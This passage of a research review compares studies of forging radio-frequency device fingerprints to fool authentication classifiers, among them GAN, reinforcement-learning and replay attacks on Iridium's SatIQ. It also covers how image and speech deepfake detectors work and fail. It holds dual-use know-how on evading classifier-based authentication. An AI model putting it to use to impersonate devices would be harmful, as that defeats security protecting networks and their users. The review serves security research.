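More receiving antennas help the defender by giving it several versions of each signal to compare. Four receiving antennas reduce the GAN's evasion rate from 76.2% to 62.0%, but the rate rises to 81.2% if the spoofer also has four transmitting antennas, which let it produce more complex signals. Extra antennas on the genuine transmitter make the defender's job harder. If that transmitter has four antennas and every other radio has one, the GAN's evasion rate is 95.4%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the greater complexity of the genuine signals.

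They also varied the spoofer's position along a line perpendicular to the genuine link, with one antenna on every radio. In one test they trained the GAN at each position. In another they trained it with the spoofer 10 units from the genuine transmitter, then moved the spoofer without retraining.

| Spoofer's distance from the genuine transmitter | GAN trained there | GAN trained at 10 units, then moved |
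|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.6% | – |
| 10 | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| 11 | – | 65.2% |
| 15 | 75.6% | 61.0% |
| 20 | 54.6% | 56.2% |

Moving by one unit lowers the spoofer's success rate by 11 percentage points. Retraining the generator recovers nearly all of the loss at a distance of 15 but none of it at 20, so the outdated generator is probably not the main problem at 20. In this model, average received power falls with the square of the distance. If a spoofer 20 units away transmits at the same power as the genuine transmitter, the defender receives its signal at a fifth of the genuine signal's strength.

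### How good were the forgeries?

Shi and colleagues describe the forgeries as signals that "cannot be statistically distinguished" from genuine ones, but their figures contradict this. The detector accepts 92.7% of genuine signals, so it would also accept 92.7% of perfect imitations. With one antenna on every radio, it accepts only 76.2% of the forgeries. The gap between these rates means that the total variation distance between genuine and forged signals is at least 0.16, apart from sampling error.

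When the spoofer has four antennas, the detector accepts every forgery, a higher rate than for the real transmitter. The generator probably produces little besides one kind of signal that the detector classifies as genuine with especially high confidence. A detector trained on the forgeries could learn to recognise that kind of signal.

The forgeries may also be of limited use. The generator's only input is random numbers, so the spoofer can't choose what data a forged signal carries. It doesn't need that control to pose as a licensed user of a frequency so that other radios keep off it, which is one of the uses Shi and colleagues mention, but it does need it to send commands to a protected network.

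The simulated fingerprint was also unusually simple. Real hardware distorts a signal in many ways, for example by amplifying strong and weak parts unequally, while the simulated device adds only a constant phase shift. The channel adds its own random phase shift, and the detector receives only the sum. If the channel's shift changed with every item and was equally likely to take any value, the device's shift would be undetectable. So the detector probably learned at least as much about the path between the two radios as about the transmitter, which would help explain why the spoofer's position matters so much.

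Shi and colleagues did use real hardware to measure processing time. The generator took less than a millisecond per signal on a small graphics processor and about 9 to 21 microseconds on a programmable chip. A spoofer could produce forgeries fast enough to use, but these measurements don't show whether the forgeries would still fool the classifier after passing through a real transmitter and channel. Reising, Tyler and colleagues, in *Improved RF Fingerprint-based Identity Verification*, object that the work was done only in simulation and that the spoofer's receiver has to be in the right place.

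The objection about placement is the weaker of the two, at least within the simulation. When Shi and colleagues moved the spoofer's receiver to points up to 10 units from the defender's, the evasion rate ranged from 60.6% to 97.8%. Some of these positions worked better for the spoofer than one right next to the defender's receiver, which is odd if the attack works because the two receivers pick up the same signal. Shi and colleagues call the effect of placement complex, but they give one figure per setting and don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

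The defender's detector was trained to separate one transmitter from others that weren't imitating it. It was never trained on GAN forgeries, and it stayed fixed throughout the experiment. The results show that such a detector can fail badly against a spoofer that has never queried it, but not how a detector trained on the forgeries would do. The simulation did contain one detector trained that way, the spoofer's own discriminator. Shi and colleagues don't report how many forgeries it still caught at the end, and the training losses can stop changing while it can still tell forgeries from real signals.

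The defender might even have been able to get labelled forgeries to train on. While the spoofer trains, it broadcasts its forgeries, with flags that identify them, to a receiver right next to the defender's. The defender could record the forgeries and the flags, unless the spoofer encrypts the flags.

### Learning from acceptances and rejections

The two-radio spoofer needs a second receiver and a supply of genuine signals. *Penetrating RF Fingerprinting-based Authentication with a Generative Adversarial Attack* (Karunaratne, Krijestorac and Cabric, 2020) describes a spoofer that needs neither. It has one radio and learns from the defender only whether each of its signals was accepted. It also knows the format of the genuine signals, but not their fingerprints.

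In their main simulation, the defender authorises ten transmitters, and the spoofer succeeds if the detector takes it for any of them. The simulated fingerprint comes from the power amplifier, which turns an intended signal value z into

z (1 + ψ₀|z|² + ψ₁|z|⁴),

where ψ₀ and ψ₁ differ from device to device. The stronger the signal, the more the amplifier distorts it.

The spoofer starts with an ordinary signal of 256 values that carries data. A neural network alters each value before transmission. The alterations must be small enough for the defender to still decode the message, so the main experiment limits them to 20%. The network learns by reinforcement learning, which makes alterations more likely if they led the defender to accept the signal.

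The spoofer can't tell from a single verdict on the whole signal which of the 256 alterations helped. To judge the alteration at one position, it keeps everything up to that position, has its network generate the rest again, transmits the result and records the verdict. It repeats this for every position, so each update of the network takes 256 verdicts.

Before the spoofer was trained, the detector accepted fewer than 10% of its signals in all but the noisiest conditions. After training, the detector accepted nearly all of them when the signal was at least 100 times as strong as the noise. This was true on a channel with only noise and on one with fading, echoes and timing errors. A small test with eight real radios showed the same trend.

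On the simple channel, the attack took about 100 updates, or 25,600 verdicts, far more than the roughly 1,000 queries that NIST gives for recent attacks on other classifiers. Karunaratne and colleagues point out that a spoofer could attract less suspicion by spreading them over a day, at one every 3.4 seconds. However, almost all of the early verdicts would be rejections, so a defender that limited failed attempts or stopped answering strangers would cut off the spoofer's only source of information. Karunaratne and colleagues leave the case of a defender that limits its answers for future work. They also assume that the spoofer is close to the authorised transmitters and far from the receiver, so that their signals all pass through similar channels.

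Karunaratne and colleagues also checked whether the spoofer had learned a real fingerprint or only a weakness in one detector. They trained two spoofers, each against a different copy of the same detector design, and tested both spoofers' signals on six detectors for the same ten transmitters.

| Detector tested | Evasion rate, spoofer trained on copy 1 | Evasion rate, spoofer trained on copy 2 |
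|---|---|---|
| Either copy of the original design | 99.9% | 100% |
| Two detectors with one output per transmitter, plus one for strangers | 51% and 55% | 28% and 89% |
| Two detectors with a separate yes/no classifier per transmitter | 55% and 45% | 22% and 36% |

A spoofer that reproduced a genuine fingerprint should do about equally well against all six. Karunaratne and colleagues conclude that their spoofer had instead learned to produce adversarial examples, signals that exploit how a particular design makes its decisions.

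The table also helps answer the question about retraining that Shi and colleagues' experiment leaves open. A second copy of the detector, trained separately but without forgeries, was just as easy to fool as the first, so a defender who only repeats the original training should expect to gain nothing. Switching to a different design helps, but the spoofer still gets through between a fifth and nine tenths of the time, and it could then start learning again against the new detector.

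This is another reason to be cautious about the GAN result. Shi and colleagues gave the spoofer's discriminator and the defender's detector almost the same design. Both had three fully connected hidden layers, though with different numbers of neurons. A defender with a different kind of network might have rejected more of the forgeries.

### A colluding receiver

A receiver that helps the spoofer from a distance is called a colluder. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Colluding RF Fingerprint Impersonation Attack Based on Generative Adversarial Network*, simulated a GAN in which the colluder compares the spoofer's signals with the genuine ones and reports the differences. This approach can fail where signals bounce off walls and vehicles, because the colluder and the defender receive them through different channels. A forgery that matches the genuine signals at the colluder may not match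 them at the defender.

A team led by a different Xu found a way around this problem in *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). They noted that defenders have a similar difficulty, because their detectors must recognise a device after it has moved. Some detectors therefore use a feature of the signal that is meant to stay the same when the channel changes. If the colluder computes the same feature, its location no longer matters much.

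The feature comes from the strength of the signal at each frequency. A channel multiplies the signal's strength at each frequency by some factor, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log P(ω) = 2 log |F(ω)| + 2 log |H(ω)| + constant.

P(ω) is the received power at frequency ω, F(ω) describes the signal as it left the transmitter's hardware, and H(ω) is the channel's effect. The detector subtracts from log P(ω) its average over all frequencies. If the channel weakens every frequency equally, log |H(ω)| is a constant, so the subtraction removes it and leaves only the transmitter's contribution. Echoes weaken some frequencies more than others, so when they are strong, the subtraction doesn't fully remove the channel's effect.

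*Replicating the Signature* (Albousayri and Hamdaoui, 2026) generates signals with a variational autoencoder, which compresses a signal into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds a signal from them. Albousayri and Hamdaoui trained it to keep the rebuilt signal close to a normal one, to match the target device's feature and to make the detector attribute the signal to the target device. The colluder has the defender's actual detector for this training, including its parameters, so the spoofer is much better informed than in either earlier design. The attack succeeded with this access but failed when the spoofer had to train its own stand-in for the detector.

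The evaluation was entirely simulated, with ten genuine devices and one spoofer that differed only in how their hardware handled the two components of a radio signal. In most channels, more than 95% of the forgeries passed as the intended device. But results varied widely when the signal arrived only through reflections: 97.4% passed in one simulated office, 0.20% in another and 12.4% on a street with moving vehicles. With a strong direct path, close to 100% passed in all three settings.

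The two failures fit the arithmetic above, because the feature is least stable when echoes dominate. But they don't necessarily mean that the defender is safe there, because an unstable feature may also keep the detector from recognising genuine devices, which would make it of little use. Xu and colleagues don't report how often it recognises genuine devices under the same conditions.

The 2025 team also tested a version of the attack in which the spoofer imitated the raw signal instead of the feature, and the detector's verdicts were close to random. Placement mattered less for Shi and colleagues, whose spoofer's receiver could be well away from the defender's, probably because their channel had no echoes and changed only the signal's strength and phase.

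A GAN also failed, and the detector kept assigning its forgeries to the wrong device. The GAN's discriminator quickly became so confident that the generator could learn little from it. If the team had tested only a GAN, this detector would have looked secure. The autoencoder defeated it because its training doesn't depend on a discriminator that the generator can still fool.

### Defenders that train on forgeries

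Defenders can use the same methods. *Adversarial-Resilient RF Fingerprinting* (2025) describes a GAN that a defender trains on signals from its own trusted devices, so that the discriminator learns to separate them from synthetic imitations. The design follows an earlier one by Roy and colleagues. *Device Authentication Codes based on RF Fingerprinting using Deep Learning* (2020) points out that Roy and colleagues tested their detector on fakes from their own generator, not on signals from an unauthorised device. Such a test measures how well the discriminator detects fakes from the generator it was trained against, but a spoofer with a different generator may make different mistakes.

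*Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication* (Sagduyu and Erpek, 2024) proposes adversarial training as a defence, in which a classifier learns from attacked signals with their correct labels. The paper uses recorded signals from LoRa, a long-range radio standard for low-power devices. The training prepares the classifier for the attacks in its training data, but not necessarily for others.

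Khandan Boroujeni, Bagheri and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust MIMO Physical Layer Authentication for Non-Stationary Channels*, simulated a defender that keeps updating while in use. The defender tries to recognise a transmitter by repeatedly measuring the channel between them, and the spoofer uses a GAN to imitate those measurements. For each measurement, the defender calculates how much more likely it is to come from the genuine transmitter than from the spoofer. It adds up this evidence over time and decides once the total is high or low enough. It therefore has the advantage, described in section 2, of judging many items from one source.

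The detector had an AUC of 0.93 against the GAN when it did not update its model of the genuine transmitter. The AUC fell to 0.91 when obstacles sometimes blocked the direct path, and rose to 0.97 when the detector treated "genuine but blocked" as a separate possibility. It was close to 1 when the detector also updated its model after each measurement.

The defender did much better here than with the frozen detectors, but the spoofer had a harder task and less information. It had to imitate a whole series of measurements, and its GAN trained against its own discriminator, never against the detector it had to fool. Updating the detector could also create a weakness. In the procedure Khandan Boroujeni and colleagues describe, each measurement changes the detector's model of the genuine transmitter before the detector identifies the sender. A spoofer that starts close to the genuine pattern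 and drifts away slowly might shift that model with it, and the simulation doesn't include such a spoofer.

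## What changes when the forged signal crosses real hardware and a real channel?

In many tests of radio spoofing, researchers feed the forged signal straight into the classifier as data instead of transmitting it, a shortcut that Albousayri and Hamdaoui call *direct injection*. In an over-the-air test, a real transmitter sends the forgery to the defender's receiver, and the transmitter, the path and the receiver each alter it. Playing a synthetic voice through a loudspeaker, instead of submitting the audio file, alters it in a similar way. If the alterations are large and hard to predict, a forgery that fools the classifier when fed in as data may fail when it is transmitted or played aloud.

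### Where a fingerprint comes from

A radio fingerprint comes from components that are slightly off specification. One is the oscillator, which generates the carrier wave that the transmitter modifies to send data. No two oscillators run at exactly the same frequency, and the difference between the transmitter's and the receiver's is the *frequency offset*. In Bluetooth's band, around 2.4 gigahertz, an error of one part in a million is 2,400 cycles per second.

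The transmitter builds its signal from two copies of the carrier, called I and Q, which should be exactly a quarter of a cycle apart. By setting the strength of each copy, it can give their sum any strength and phase. *I/Q imbalance* means that one copy is a little too strong or that the gap between them isn't exactly a quarter of a cycle. A small constant can also leak into either copy. For Bluetooth Low Energy, the low-power version that many sensors use, Albousayri and Hamdaoui write the two components as

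I = (1 − a) cos(φ − θ/2) + I₀

Q = (1 + a) sin(φ + θ/2) + Q₀

where φ is the phase that carries the data, a is the imbalance in strength, θ is the imbalance in phase, and I₀ and Q₀ are the leaks. In a perfect transmitter, a, θ, I₀ and Q₀ would all be zero. The frequency offset then rotates the whole signal steadily over time.

The power amplifier comes near the end of the chain, so it distorts a signal that earlier components have already distorted. A later filter may hide some of these distortions. *On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the fingerprint as the output of the whole chain rather than as a list of separate defects.

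### What a forger has to cancel

Let T(x) be an intended signal x after the genuine transmitter has distorted it, H the effect of the path to the defender, and R the effect of the defender's receiver. Ignoring noise, the classifier gets

R(H(T(x))).

A forger has a different transmitter, A, and usually a different path, H′. If it feeds its transmitter the signal x′, the classifier gets

R(H′(A(x′))).

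The defender's receiver distorts both signals, so the forger doesn't need to know R. For a perfect forgery, the forger has to choose x′ so that, after passing through its own transmitter and path, it matches the genuine signal arriving at the receiver, meaning H′(A(x′)) = H(T(x)).

The attacker can't measure T(x) directly, because its recording of the genuine device also includes the effects of the channel to its own receiver and that receiver's distortions. Any error in its estimate of T(x) then passes through its own transmitter and the channel to the defender. Zhang and colleagues point out that a later component in this chain can amplify an earlier error, rather than only adding to it.

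But a forgery can be imperfect, because the defender accepts a range of fingerprints for each device. The forged fingerprint only needs to fall inside that range reliably enough to get the forger's messages through. Zhang and colleagues offer this as a way to think about forgery and don't estimate how often a forger would succeed, which depends on the equipment and the channel.

### Early impersonation attacks

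*Physical-layer Identification of Wireless Devices*, Danev's 2011 doctoral dissertation at ETH Zurich, has a chapter on impersonation attacks that Danev and three colleagues had published in 2010. They attacked fingerprints based on *modulation features*, which a receiver measures in the part of the signal that carries data, and fingerprints based on the *transient*, the brief irregular burst as a transmitter switches on.

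The attackers impersonated modulation features with close to 100% success. They could reproduce transients only over a wire, because the antennas and the channel changed the copy too much when they sent it through the air.

They copied modulation features in two ways. In one, a software-defined radio, whose signal processing runs in software, sent signals adjusted to have the target's features. In the other, an arbitrary waveform generator replayed a recording of the target's signal. This laboratory instrument reproduces a signal very precisely but costs more than many attackers can afford. A suitable software-defined radio is cheaper, at about $440. *SATversary* (Smailes, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), which studied what a forger can do with such a radio, reports that a later attempt to replay recordings with software-defined radios, at lower sampling rates, had limited success.

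### Spoofing a satellite

Fingerprinting suits old satellites because many lack cryptographic protection and nobody can install it in orbit. Smailes and colleagues attacked SatIQ, a system that some of them had built to authenticate messages from Iridium, a constellation of 66 communication satellites. SatIQ uses a neural network to reduce each message's header to a fingerprint, then measures its distance from the fingerprint of a stored example from the same transmitter. It accepts the message if the distance is below a threshold.

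SatIQ checks only the header, so a forger can replay a genuine header and attach any message to it. The forger's difficulty is that its radio leaves a fingerprint on the replayed header. The spoofer that Shi and colleagues simulated could not control the content of its signals in this way.

Smailes and colleagues trained a GAN to remove it. The generator altered genuine headers before transmission. One software-defined radio then sent them along a cable to another, in most tests through a channel emulator, which reproduces the fading and echoes of a real path. The discriminator compared the received headers with genuine ones. The generator therefore learned from signals that had already crossed real hardware, and training required no access to SatIQ.

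| Path from forger to receiver | Equal error rate, plain replay | Equal error rate, GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Cable only | 39.1% | 41.9% |
| Good channel (rural, line of sight) | 26.4% | 39.8% |
| Bad channel (dense city, no line of sight) | 26.35% | 26.54% |

A higher rate is better for the forger, and a rate of 50% would mean SatIQ did no better than chance. The GAN helped a lot in the good channel but hardly at all in the bad one. Smailes and colleagues say that fading dominated in the bad channel and the GAN couldn't consistently undo it. The generator has to alter the header before transmission, so it can correct for a constant distortion but not for echoes that change unpredictably from one message to the next.

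The cable results suggest that SatIQ barely detects the forger's hardware. With no channel, its equal error rate on plain replays was already 39.1%. Adding even a good channel made replays much easier to catch, and the GAN then raised the error rate back to about the cable level. The GAN probably learned mostly to cancel the channel. When Smailes and colleagues switched to other radios of the same model, the attack worked almost as well without retraining, so a forger could train once and use the result on several radios.

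Only the forger's signals passed through the emulator. The genuine messages were recordings from the satellites, so the "bad channel" degraded only the forged signals. A forger who can choose a location would look for one with a clear line of sight.

SatIQ was also weak against plain replays, which don't need a GAN. At the equal error threshold, it rejects more than a quarter of genuine messages, which no operator would accept. Loosening the threshold until it rejects only 5% of genuine messages can only raise the evasion rate, so at least 26.4% of plain replays and 39.8% of GAN forgeries would get through in the good channel.

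Making SatIQ reject a genuine message is much easier than making it accept a forged one, because a jammer only has to push the fingerprint away from its expected position, in any direction, while a spoofer has to move it to one particular place. Smailes and colleagues calculated an interfering signal that made SatIQ reject half of the genuine messages with at most about a thousandth of their power. The channel made little difference to this attack.

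### The forger's discriminator as a detector

Training the GAN also produced a discriminator that had learned to tell replayed headers from genuine ones, and Smailes and colleagues tried it as a detector. Its equal error rate was 0.37%, compared with 26.35% for SatIQ, on plain replays sent through the bad channel from the radios used in training. With other radios of the same model, the discriminator's rate was 0.42%. Cheap radios evidently leave marks on a replayed signal, and SatIQ missed them because it was trained only on genuine satellites.

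The discriminator did much worse on an existing collection of replays, made with a different model of radio.

| Stored examples compared with each message | Equal error rate, discriminator | Equal error rate, SatIQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 17.1% | 9.7% |
| 16 | 15.9% | 7.7% |

With one stored example, the two systems performed about equally well. SatIQ improved much more when it could compare each message with several examples. The discriminator had probably learned to recognise the equipment it was trained on. In the first test, every replay had passed through the same kind of radio and the same emulator, and no genuine message had, so any trace of that equipment identified a message as a replay. Smailes and colleagues recommend training on many kinds of radio before deploying such a detector.

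More importantly, all of these tests used plain replays. Smailes and colleagues didn't report how well the finished discriminator detects forgeries from its own generator, or from a new generator trained to fool it. A generator could learn to remove the kind of marks that the discriminator detects so easily. The 0.4% therefore comes from a test with an unaware attacker, and is little evidence of how the discriminator would perform against an adaptive one.

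Training the discriminator requires genuine messages from only one transmitter, while SatIQ needs examples from many, so the operator of a single satellite could use the discriminator.

### Measuring a fingerprint directly

Albousayri and Hamdaoui measured the target's imperfections and wrote them into a new signal, rather than training a generator to fool a detector. Their model uses eight numbers to describe a device. Four are a, θ, I₀ and Q₀ from the formula above, and two more are the frequency offset and a constant phase shift. The other two describe how smoothly and how far the signal's frequency moves as it encodes each bit.

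Nobody knows the true values of these numbers for a real device, so a network can't learn to estimate them from labelled examples. Albousayri and Hamdaoui trained theirs by reconstruction:

1. A receiver captures a signal, and ordinary software decodes its bits.
2. The network estimates the eight numbers from the signal's phase.
3. A fixed formula builds a new signal from the bits and the estimates.
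4. Training adjusts the network to make the new signal match the captured one.

The forger can then combine the target's eight numbers with any message. In a second version of the attack, it also slightly alters the signal to fool a surrogate detector that it trained on signals captured with its own receiver.

The targets were 31 Bluetooth boards of the same model. With 12 devices enrolled, more than 97% of forgeries passed as the intended device when injected directly, even if the forger had no access to the defender's classifier or receiver. The autoencoder attack of Xu and colleagues works only with access to the classifier. A standard attack that alters a clean signal succeeded about 63% of the time, also only with full access, and corrupted nearly 15% of the message's bits.

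With all 31 devices enrolled, the attack's success rate dropped to between 39.6% and 50.3%, compared with about 3% for random guessing. Larger groups contain devices with similar fingerprints, so the classifier starts to confuse genuine devices too. The lower success rate therefore doesn't mean that the defender was safer. The classifier also had to assign every signal to an enrolled device, so a forgery that missed its target still passed as another authorised device. The attack has not been tested against an authenticator that can reject signals from unknown devices.

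There is some evidence that Albousayri and Hamdaoui's forgeries imitate the fingerprint itself. They did about equally well against five convolutional networks and a transformer, and somewhat worse against a recurrent network. Karunaratne and colleagues' spoofer, by contrast, had learned the weaknesses of one detector design and did much worse against others.

Bluetooth Low Energy may be an unusually easy target, though. Its signal has constant strength, so the amplifier affects all of it the same way, and the eight numbers don't include amplifier distortion. A Wi-Fi signal varies in strength, so a forger would also have to model the amplifier.

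### From data to transmission

Albousayri and Hamdaoui then transmitted the forgeries from a software-defined radio in four settings.

| Setting | Signal-to-noise ratio | Signal power relative to noise |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 38 dB | about 6,300 times |
| 1.5 m, line of sight | 26 dB | about 400 times |
| 1.5 m, metal reflector in the way | 13.5–16 dB | 22–40 times |
| 7 m, many echoes | 9–13 dB | 8–20 times |

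The success rate fell steadily as the signal got weaker relative to the noise. Part of the loss came from the forger's own fingerprint. Transmission shifted the frequency by about 870 cycles per second, roughly a third of a millionth of the carrier frequency, and added tiny constant leaks, but it hardly changed the other impairments. When Albousayri and Hamdaoui subtracted these shifts in advance, success rose by up to 20% and came close to the direct injection results.

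A real forger may be unable to make this correction so exactly. A frequency offset is the difference between the frequencies of two radios' oscillators, so part of the shift may come from the defender's receiver, which the forger can't examine. The longest distance tested was also only 7 metres. But the forger doesn't have to learn anything complicated about its own transmitter, and direct injection exaggerated the threat less than one might expect.

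The defender's choice of input mattered more. Classifiers that used the raw signal were among the easiest to fool, whether the forged signal was fed to them directly as data or sent over the air. Classifiers were harder to fool when they used either of two inputs based on the signal's strength at each frequency, both designed to resist channel effects. Those that used the *phase derivative*, the change in the signal's phase from one sample to the next, were the hardest to fool and also the most accurate at recognising genuine devices in new places and on new frequencies.

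Using the phase derivative as the detector's input appears to help the defender with no downside, which is rare, but the forger hadn't adapted to it and used raw signals for its surrogate detector throughout. The version of the attack without a surrogate also did worst against the phase derivative, so the surrogate's mismatched input doesn't fully explain the result. Still, a forger who knew about this input could train a surrogate on it or tune the estimates to reproduce it, and Albousayri and Hamdaoui didn't test either.

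### What honest variation costs the defender

A detector has to keep accepting a genuine device when the device moves, warms up or restarts. AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023), in *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, studied why classifiers trained on one day often fail on the next. They connected six transmitters to a receiver by cable, one at a time, which removed nearly all of the channel effects that most researchers had blamed. When they switched the radios off and on between training and testing, average accuracy was 30% to 60%, where guessing would give 17%. When they left the radios running for three days, accuracy was about 99%.

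They restarted both the transmitter and the receiver, so the experiment doesn't show which one changed the fingerprint. Either would be a problem in practice, since devices lose power and receivers need updates. AlHazbi and colleagues reduced the effect by giving the network pictures instead of raw signals. Each picture shows how 100,000 samples are distributed over the possible values of I and Q, which averages out much of the noise. In tests over four days with restarts, in a house with no line of sight between the radios, this raised accuracy from about 45% to 85%.

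Classifiers also lose accuracy when the environment or receiver changes. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels*, cite an experiment in which accuracy fell from 85% to 9% when the test signals came from a different environment. In another, a small change in the receiver's hardware reduced accuracy by about 20%. They propose recording the same transmitter with an old and a new receiver and training a small network to translate between the two receivers. In simulation, with 12 transmitters and a strong signal, this kept accuracy above 90%.

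If the defender can't remove this variation, it has to tolerate it, which makes forgery easier. Suppose a single number describes the fingerprint, its value for the genuine device follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the defender accepts the middle 95%. A forger whose signals have the same spread but miss the genuine average by 3 gets through about 15% of the time. If restarts and changes of channel double the genuine device's spread, the defender has to double the range it accepts, and the same forger, sending the same signals, now gets through 82% of the time.

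The defender can keep the range narrow by updating its record of each device as the fingerprint drifts, but Smailes and colleagues showed how a forger could exploit these updates. The system they tested replaced its stored example whenever a message was close enough to accept but different enough to suggest drift. They calculated a series of messages that each passed and moved the stored example a little closer to another transmitter, until the system accepted that transmitter instead of the genuine one. The attack needed more messages as the acceptance threshold became stricter, and it failed under the strictest thresholds.

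This attack used the internals of SatIQ's network, and Smailes and colleagues leave open whether a cheap radio could transmit such precisely designed messages. They suggest that operators control when updates happen, or pick the new example at random from recent messages, so that a forger would have to sustain the attack for much longer. The self-updating detector of Khandan Boroujeni and colleagues may need a similar precaution.

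A classifier can also accept an unauthorised radio that isn't imitating an authorised one. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) describes a network trained to recognise four authorised radios in a laboratory. A fifth radio, absent from the training data, sent the same kind of messages without trying to copy a fingerprint. When this radio sent the message used in training, the network attributed 98% of its signals to one of the authorised radios.

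The researchers then had the network reject any signal it was less than 95% confident about. It rejected only 5% of the stranger's signals in one test and 21% in another. The evasion rate was therefore at least 79%, higher than the 76.2% that Shi and colleagues' simulated GAN spoofer achieved after training. The detectors aren't directly comparable, because Shi and colleagues had trained theirs on signals from other transmitters as well as the genuine one. This network was trained on only four radios, and its confidence measured which of the four fitted best, not whether any of them fitted well. The researchers conclude that, along with the fingerprints, it had learned the receiver's surroundings and the pattern of the messages, which anyone transmitting in the same room could reproduce.

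Reports of high accuracy often don't cover this kind of failure. *To See or Not to See* (Feng and Sehatbakhsh, 2025), a survey of device fingerprinting, found that only a few studies of radio fingerprints considered spoofing.

### When physics favours each side

The forger's hardware does little to stop the forger if its distortions are constant. A forger can measure them once, as Albousayri and Hamdaoui did, or rehearse with a second radio, as Smailes and colleagues did, and correct every later signal in software. Hardware protects the defender better when the detector relies on detail that a cheap transmitter can't reproduce. But the defender then needs a receiver good enough to measure that detail, and the detail must still be measurable after the genuine device's signal has travelled through the air.

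An unpredictable channel is harder for a forger to overcome, but it helps the defender only if the genuine device has a better path to the receiver than the forger does. A fixed sensor might have this advantage if it has a clear line of sight to a receiver inside a guarded site and forgers have to transmit from outside through walls. If the device is a phone that moves around a city, the forger can have the advantage, because the defender has to accept a wide range of fingerprints while the forger can stand still near the receiver and transmit a strong signal.

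A defender can also make signals harder to prepare in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest sending each device a random challenge that its reply must reflect, which would stop a forger who can only replay recordings but would do less against one who can put a fingerprint on any message. Albousayri and Hamdaoui tested a similar setup by estimating the eight numbers from the first half of a signal and having the defender judge only the second half. The forger's success rate fell by only 8.5–13.7%, because the hardware distorts both halves in the same way.

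A fingerprint is useful because it stays consistent. When Albousayri and Hamdaoui let their boards warm up for six minutes, each board's frequency offset and constant leaks stayed recognisable across two receivers, three frequencies, and both cable and air. A defender could use such features without retraining for every new setting, but a forger with its own receiver can measure them just as well.

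## Can detectors of synthetic images and speech catch fakes made to evade them?

Someone who wants a synthetic picture or voice to pass as a genuine recording only has to remove the traces that the generator left, because the fake can appear to come from any camera or microphone. A radio spoofer, by contrast, has to imitate one particular device.

### What the detectors respond to

Many image generators compute a picture on a coarse grid and then enlarge it. They fill in each new pixel from its neighbours by the same rule, which leaves a faint pattern that repeats every few pixels. People can't see the pattern, but it appears as a few strong peaks in a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. One of the detectors that Carlini and Farid attacked in 2020 relies on this pattern, which its designers considered common to GANs.

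Most newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. Some detectors run a suspect picture through such a model and measure how closely the model can rebuild it. The model can usually rebuild generated pictures more closely than photographs.

Speech synthesisers often end with a vocoder, which turns a rough description of the sound into a waveform and leaves traces too. These traces are becoming less useful for detecting fakes. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) point out in *ASVspoof 5* that neural codecs, which compress sound with a neural network, can leave similar traces in genuine speech.

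A detector may also learn a difference that has nothing to do with the generator. Carlini and Farid averaged the edits that fooled one detector and found a regular pattern aligned with the 8×8 blocks of JPEG compression. They suspected that the detector had learned a compression artefact in its training data. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, describe a compression bias in GenImage, a widely used collection, and compress all its generated pictures before testing to reduce this bias. In speech, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, warn that detectors trained on some older collections learn to equate poor sound quality with fakes.

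### When the detector knows the generator

A detector is most likely to succeed when its designers can train it on plenty of output from the generator it will face. To test detectors under these conditions, Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, trained a separate diffusion model to imitate each of 19 collections of pictures, from handwritten digits to photographs of food. They then trained six detectors on equal numbers of real and generated pictures and tested them on new ones.

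Four of the detectors were small networks, two with about 40,000 parameters and two with about 520,000. At each size, one network received the picture's pixels and the other received its Fourier transform. The last two detectors used ResNet-18, an 11-million-parameter network already trained to classify photographs. The team retrained only the last layer of one and the whole network for the other.

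A collection's complexity was measured as its size after compression in the PNG image format divided by its original size. All pictures in this test were 32 by 32 pixels.

| Collection | Complexity | Average accuracy of all six detectors | Smallest network, using pixels | ResNet, fully retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (greyscale) | 0.40 | 76.3% | 72.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 0.53 | 98.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
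| Skin lesions | 0.54 | 98.8% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 0.70 | 89.1% | 57.7% | 99.9% |
| Food | 0.75 | 84.8% | 57.7% | 99.9% |

On average, the detectors did best on collections of intermediate complexity. Aczel and colleagues explain that the generator learns a simple collection almost perfectly, so it makes few errors to detect, while the variety in a complex collection hides the generator's errors.

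The second half of this explanation holds only for weak detectors. On food pictures, the smallest network was barely better than guessing, but the fully retrained ResNet was almost never wrong. The generator had therefore left errors that the small network couldn't use, a limitation of small detectors that Arora and colleagues analysed. Even the ResNet made mistakes on the simple collections, so the generator had come closer to the real pictures there. Colour may also matter, because the four simplest collections are all greyscale and the detectors that used Fourier transforms generally did much better on colour pictures.

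Larger images were easier to classify. On a collection of medical scans, all six detectors were very accurate at 128×128 pixels, but most did considerably worse at 32×32. The generator had more trouble with fine detail at the larger size, which left more errors for the detectors to detect.

The word "unwinnable" in the title rests on a proof that no detector can beat guessing if generated and genuine pictures have exactly the same distribution, the limit described in section 2. The proof doesn't show that generators will ever match that distribution, and the ones tested were far from doing so. The fully retrained ResNet scored at least 99% on 14 of the 19 collections. Its worst score was 93.8%, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.876 (2 × 0.938 − 1), ignoring sampling error. Aczel and colleagues expect detectors to lose eventually. They may be right about future generators,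 but the experiments don't support that forecast.

The experiments also don't show that detectors are winning, because none of the generators learned from a detector, and every detector had many labelled examples from the generator it was tested against. A detector in use can't count on either advantage.

### Unfamiliar generators and fakes in circulation

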